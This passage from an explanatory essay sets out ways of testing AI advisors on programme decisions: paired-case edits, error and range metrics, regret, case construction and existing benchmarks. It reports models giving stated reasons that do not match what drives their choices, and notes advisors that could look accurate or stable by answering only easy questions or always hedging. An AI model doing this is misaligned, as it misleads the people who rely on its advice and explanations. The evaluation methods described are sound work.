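Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, ran a large test of this kind on complaints to American financial companies. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option, decided whether each customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. The relevant edits added a documented bank error or recast the problem as the customer's own mistake. The irrelevant edits rewrote each complaint in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, education levels and social positions.

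The relevant edits moved the decisions 49 to 387 times as much as the largest average gap between styles. Yet two style versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time. With GPT-5-mini, 23 percent of complaints did not get the same decision about money in all 36 styles. Most of this variation did not show up in the averages because a rewrite could help one customer and hurt another. A tester who compared only average recommendations could miss the same problem in a coaching advisor.

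Writing style is also easier to ignore than a plausible business fact. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs and sometimes included an obviously irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border. The models named that attribute as the most important one in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of choices. An advisor could pass a test made of such facts and still react to an irrelevant fact about staff turnover, so a useful test should include irrelevant facts that seem relevant.

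Another test measured the two abilities separately. The question-answering agent in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) succeeded in 92 percent of cases where an edit only reworded the evidence, but in 69 percent where it changed the meaning. This pattern is closer to X's fault than to Y's. Some edits deleted the passage that supported an answer, and a comparison system kept giving the old answer. Testers of a coaching advisor could likewise delete the only trial showing that a moderator matters and check whether the advisor stops relying on that moderator.

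An advisor that rarely changes its answer may still be wrong. In *DeReLab*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models a set of rules and then added facts one at a time. They counted an "intrusion error" when a model changed its answer after an irrelevant fact and the new answer was wrong. GPT-5.1 made this error about 1 percent of the time, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B made it about a third of the time. Gemma-4-E4B made it only 4 to 6 percent of the time, but just 31 to 45 percent of its answers after irrelevant facts were right, because it kept repeating earlier mistakes.

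Nearly all the models also accepted facts that supported their current answer more reliably than facts that contradicted it. Testers who add the changed fact partway through a conversation should therefore start some cases from an answer of "adopt" and others from "decline".

### Errors, ranges and regret

A paired-case test shows when advice moves but not whether the estimates behind it are accurate. For that, testers can hide a trial's main result and give the advisor the other trials, a description of the setting and a small pilot from it. The advisor's typical error is then

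√[mean of (prediction − hidden result)² − mean of SE²]

where SE is the standard error of each hidden result. Subtracting SE² removes the part of the error that comes from noise in the hidden trials.

In the coaching example, with a pilot whose standard error is 6, the typical error is 4.1 points for the pooled average and 3.4 for partial pooling. An advisor with an error above 4.1 would do better to ignore the client's circumstances and use the pooled average. An advisor with an error between 3.4 and 4.1 uses some of the information in the pilot, but less than partial pooling does with a one-line formula. An advisor can get below 3.4 only by using accurate information about moderators.

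Testers can also express an error as an amount of local data. An error of 4.1 points is about what the client would get from its own trial a quarter the size of firm A's. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a similar measure, the equivalent sample size, which is how much data from the field in question an algorithm would need to predict as well as the model does.

The hidden settings must be fully separate from the visible ones. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) divides a clinical trial by hospital site instead of by patient, so the test sites are entirely new. In *ExAtlas*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict the effect in a hidden experiment from a weighted average of the effects in similar ones, excluding every other finding from the same paper.

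Their system declines to predict when the other experiments are not similar enough. It made predictions for 20 percent of experiments in management and psychology and 34 percent in education, and got the direction of the effect right in 96 percent of those cases. Declining is often sensible, but an advisor could look accurate by answering only easy questions, so testers should report how often it answers. They should also compare its accuracy on direction with that of a simple guess, such as always predicting a gain, which would be right for four of the five coaching firms.

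The advisor's ranges need a separate check. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true effect, and for 95 percent ranges it should be about 95 percent. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small models for ranges around rough numerical estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99 percent ranges contained the answer about 65 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63 percent for 90 percent ranges and 64 percent for 99 percent ranges, so asking for more confidence barely raised it. These models are now outdated, and the questions were not about programmes.

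Coverage alone would reward an advisor for giving enormous ranges. Epstein and colleagues therefore also use an interval score, for which lower is better:

score = width + (2 / α) × distance from the range to the result

The distance is zero if the result falls inside the range, and α is 0.05 for a 95 percent range. If the true effect is −3 percent, a range of −10 to 18 scores 28, while a range of 2 to 6 scores 4 + 40 × 5 = 204. If the true effect were 5 percent, the narrow range would score better, with 4 against 28.

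A tester who ignored noise in the hidden trials would wrongly call a good advisor overconfident. A correct 95 percent range for the true effect at a new coaching firm would contain about 93 percent of trial estimates with a standard error of 2, but only about 76 percent of those with a standard error of 6.

If the ranges really are too narrow, the tester can measure how far the correct answers to practice questions fall outside them and widen later ranges to match. This brought the share of correct answers inside the ranges close to its target for all the main models that Epstein and colleagues tested. But it works only if new questions resemble the practice ones, and questions about a client unlike any studied firm may not.

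The natural baseline for regret, the loss from not choosing the best option, is an advisor that gives everyone the pooled recommendation. Telling every client like the sixth firm to adopt coaching has an average regret of about 0.7 points. If an advisor that tailors its recommendations has a higher average regret, its tailoring does more harm than good. In real trials, testers don't know the best option for certain, and chance errors inflate every advisor's measured regret. Comparing two advisors avoids most of this problem, because only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison, and chance errors in those cases tend to cancel out.

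### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Freedman and Toni compared the reasons models gave with the facts that seemed to drive their choices. Each model made thousands of choices between two options with four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy. Freedman and Toni then fitted an equation to these choices:

log-odds of choosing option A = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ β<sub>f</sub>d<sub>f</sub>

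Here d<sub>f</sub> is the difference between the options on attribute f, and β<sub>f</sub> is that attribute's apparent weight in the model's choices. The apparent driver is the attribute that adds most to the case for the predicted choice. It matched the model's stated attribute only 61 percent of the time.

Some mismatches were near ties, in which naming either attribute would be fair. But Freedman and Toni also looked at 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the one that appeared to drive its choice. Removing the apparent driver changed the choice 59 percent of the time, while removing the named attribute changed it 36 percent of the time. The models' explanations were therefore often a worse guide to their choices than a simple equation.

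A tester can check an advisor's reasons without fitting an equation. The tester asks which fact about the client mattered most, deletes that fact from the description and asks again in a new conversation. The match rate is

answers that change when the stated fact disappears / answers that state a local fact

A clear shift in the estimate should count as a change, because a client may have several good reasons to adopt and losing one need not reverse the advice. The tester should also delete facts the advisor did not mention, in case one of them was the real reason. This procedure would expose advice like that in the 21-country study, where the explanations mentioned local circumstances but the portfolios hardly differed.

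### Building cases with a defensible answer

The best real cases come from trials that randomised the moderator. The Kenyan teacher trial randomised whether an NGO or the government hired the extra teachers, so a tester could describe one school system with each arrangement. Few trials have such a design, and models may remember the results, a risk that *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) also raises. As a precaution, the tester can first ask the model for the result without showing it any evidence, and drop the case if the model knows it.

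Sadhu and colleagues prevented recall by replacing every object with an invented word, such as "Kitylu". This works for logic puzzles, but in a test of advisors it would remove knowledge a good advisor should use, such as why managers need some freedom to act on their coaching.

In simulated cases, the answer key should be the best recommendation given the evidence the advisor saw. If it is instead the recommendation that turned out best, advisors will lose points for bad luck.

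Expert panels are most useful when a case depends on reasoning about mechanisms. The experts should judge each pair separately before they see any AI answers. If they disagree about whether a fact matters, the tester should keep the case, because a test made only of agreed cases would be easier than giving real advice. The tester can put disputed cases in a separate group and check whether the advisor says the question is open or suggests a pilot.

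Testers also have to check that the edits preserve the facts. In Priest's study, the models that rewrote the complaints were told to preserve every fact, but one AI auditor found material changes in 3 percent of the rewrites and another found them in 12 percent. The auditors gave the same verdict on 84.5 percent of rewrites, but most of that agreement would have arisen by chance, since both passed most rewrites. Priest found that decisions were almost as unstable among the rewrites that passed this check, so the altered facts did not explain the main result.

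Whoever writes the edits can also favour one system by accident. *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026) compares two systems that decide when new information should replace a stored memory. One changed its decision in 74 of 100 edited pairs and the other in 48. But an AI agent that knew the hypothesis wrote all the edits, and nobody reviewed them. Most of the edits changed the feature that the better system's instructions named. For a coaching test, the people who write the pairs should not know how the advisor's developers trained or prompted it.

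A test with many pairs may still cover few programmes. If there are n pairs in total, m for each programme, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same programme, the pairs are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 10 programmes, 10 pairs for each and a correlation of 0.3, the 100 pairs are worth about 27. The interval for Z's 80 relevant changes would then widen from 71–87 to about 62–91.

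Finally, the advisor should have to choose "adopt", "pilot" or "decline", so that the tester can count how often its choice changes without relying on a grader who might reward hedging. An advisor that always hedges by choosing "pilot" would look perfectly stable when irrelevant facts change but would never respond to relevant ones.

### What existing benchmarks cover

Several benchmarks test parts of an advisor's job. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) introduces PubRec-Bench, which contains 493 recommendations from 110 British and American reports on social care and child protection. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sci2Pol-Bench, which has 18 tasks and is built around 85 scientific papers and the policy briefs their authors wrote. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and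 Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, tests whether models can judge claims about policy reports.

OpenAI's HealthBench, which covers health advice, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria from 262 physicians (*Linking Knowledge to Care*, 2026). Its themes include seeking missing context and adapting to local resources and disease patterns (*Medmarks*, 2026).

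| Benchmark | What the model does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| PubRec-Bench | Writes a recommendation from the evidence in one report | Experts judged about 60% of GPT-4o's recommendations actionable |
| Sci2Pol-Bench | Interprets a paper and writes a policy brief | Best of 13 models, Grok-3-beta, averaged 77.0 out of 100 |
| RAND's test | Sorts claims into six categories of truthfulness | 48–54% accuracy |
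| HealthBench, global health | Adjusts advice to local healthcare | Failure rate of 13.7% for GPT-4o, 6.2% for o3 and 0.0% for GPT-5-thinking |

The first two benchmarks give a model one report or paper at a time, so it never has to weigh conflicting trials. A model could score well on PubRec-Bench with advice that would suit any care home. Edwards and colleagues suggest adding sensitivity to policy context as a future criterion. They also found that GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ scored their own recommendations higher, and that no automatic measure agreed closely with the experts.

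Sci2Pol-Bench checks whether a policy implication follows from a paper, which is useful for catching overstated claims. Its scores are for models from 2025 and earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones. RAND's test includes partly inaccurate and unsupported claims, but Abdurahaman and colleagues leave to future work claims that span several documents, including conflicts between sources.

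HealthBench comes closest to testing adaptation, and models have improved quickly on it. The failure rates in the table come from OpenAI and cover models from 2024 and 2025. Where the rate is zero, that part of the benchmark can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to seek needed context, or to tailor its answer to local healthcare, less often than both older models and physicians who wrote their own answers. Small models have more room to improve. *MedPsy* (2026) reports a context-seeking score of 71.7 for a model small enough to run on a personal device, though it used a different grader.

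These results show that models can ask for context and use it. But HealthBench does not pair each case with one that differs only in an irrelevant local fact, so an advisor like Y, which adapts to nearly everything, could score well on it. None of the four benchmarks would reliably distinguish Y from Z.

### What an organisation can check itself

An organisation can run a small version of the paired-case test in an afternoon, using a decision it understands well. It should start a new conversation for each question, with any memory feature switched off, so that earlier answers do not influence later ones. For the coaching question, it could try these changes:

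| Change to the question | What a good advisor should do |
|---|---|
| None | Give the same recommendation |
| Raise the break-even effect from 1 to 10 percent | Switch from adopting to declining |
| Leave out firm D's trial | Raise its estimate from 4 to about 6 percent and still recommend adopting |
| Mention that the chief executive likes coaching | Give the same estimate and recommendation |
| Change the firm's region or staff turnover | Give the same recommendation |
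| Delete the fact the advisor called most important | Change its estimate or recommendation |

Changing the break-even effect is the easiest relevant edit because the right answer is clear even when nobody knows the moderators. But an advisor can pass that test by comparing two numbers, so the organisation should also include edits to facts that it knows from experience to matter.

Ten pairs with a relevant change and ten with an irrelevant one are enough to identify a poor advisor. Suppose the organisation accepts an advisor only if its recommendation changes in at least six of the relevant pairs and at most two of the irrelevant ones. If the pairs are independent, Z would pass about 90 percent of the time, X about 5 percent and Y about 1 percent.

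Such a small test cannot measure an advisor's quality precisely. If the recommendation changes in one of ten irrelevant pairs, the true rate could be from about 2 to 40 percent. That range is a Wilson interval, one of the methods that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026) found dependable for small samples. The standard textbook interval is less reliable, especially for rates close to 100 percent.

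Many organisations also have unpublished results, which public benchmarks lack. A firm that has tried several programmes can describe each one to the advisor as it looked beforehand, ask for an estimate and a range, and compare them with what happened. It should include the programmes that failed, and use only results from a trial or another fair comparison, since a before-and-after difference could make a good estimate look wrong.
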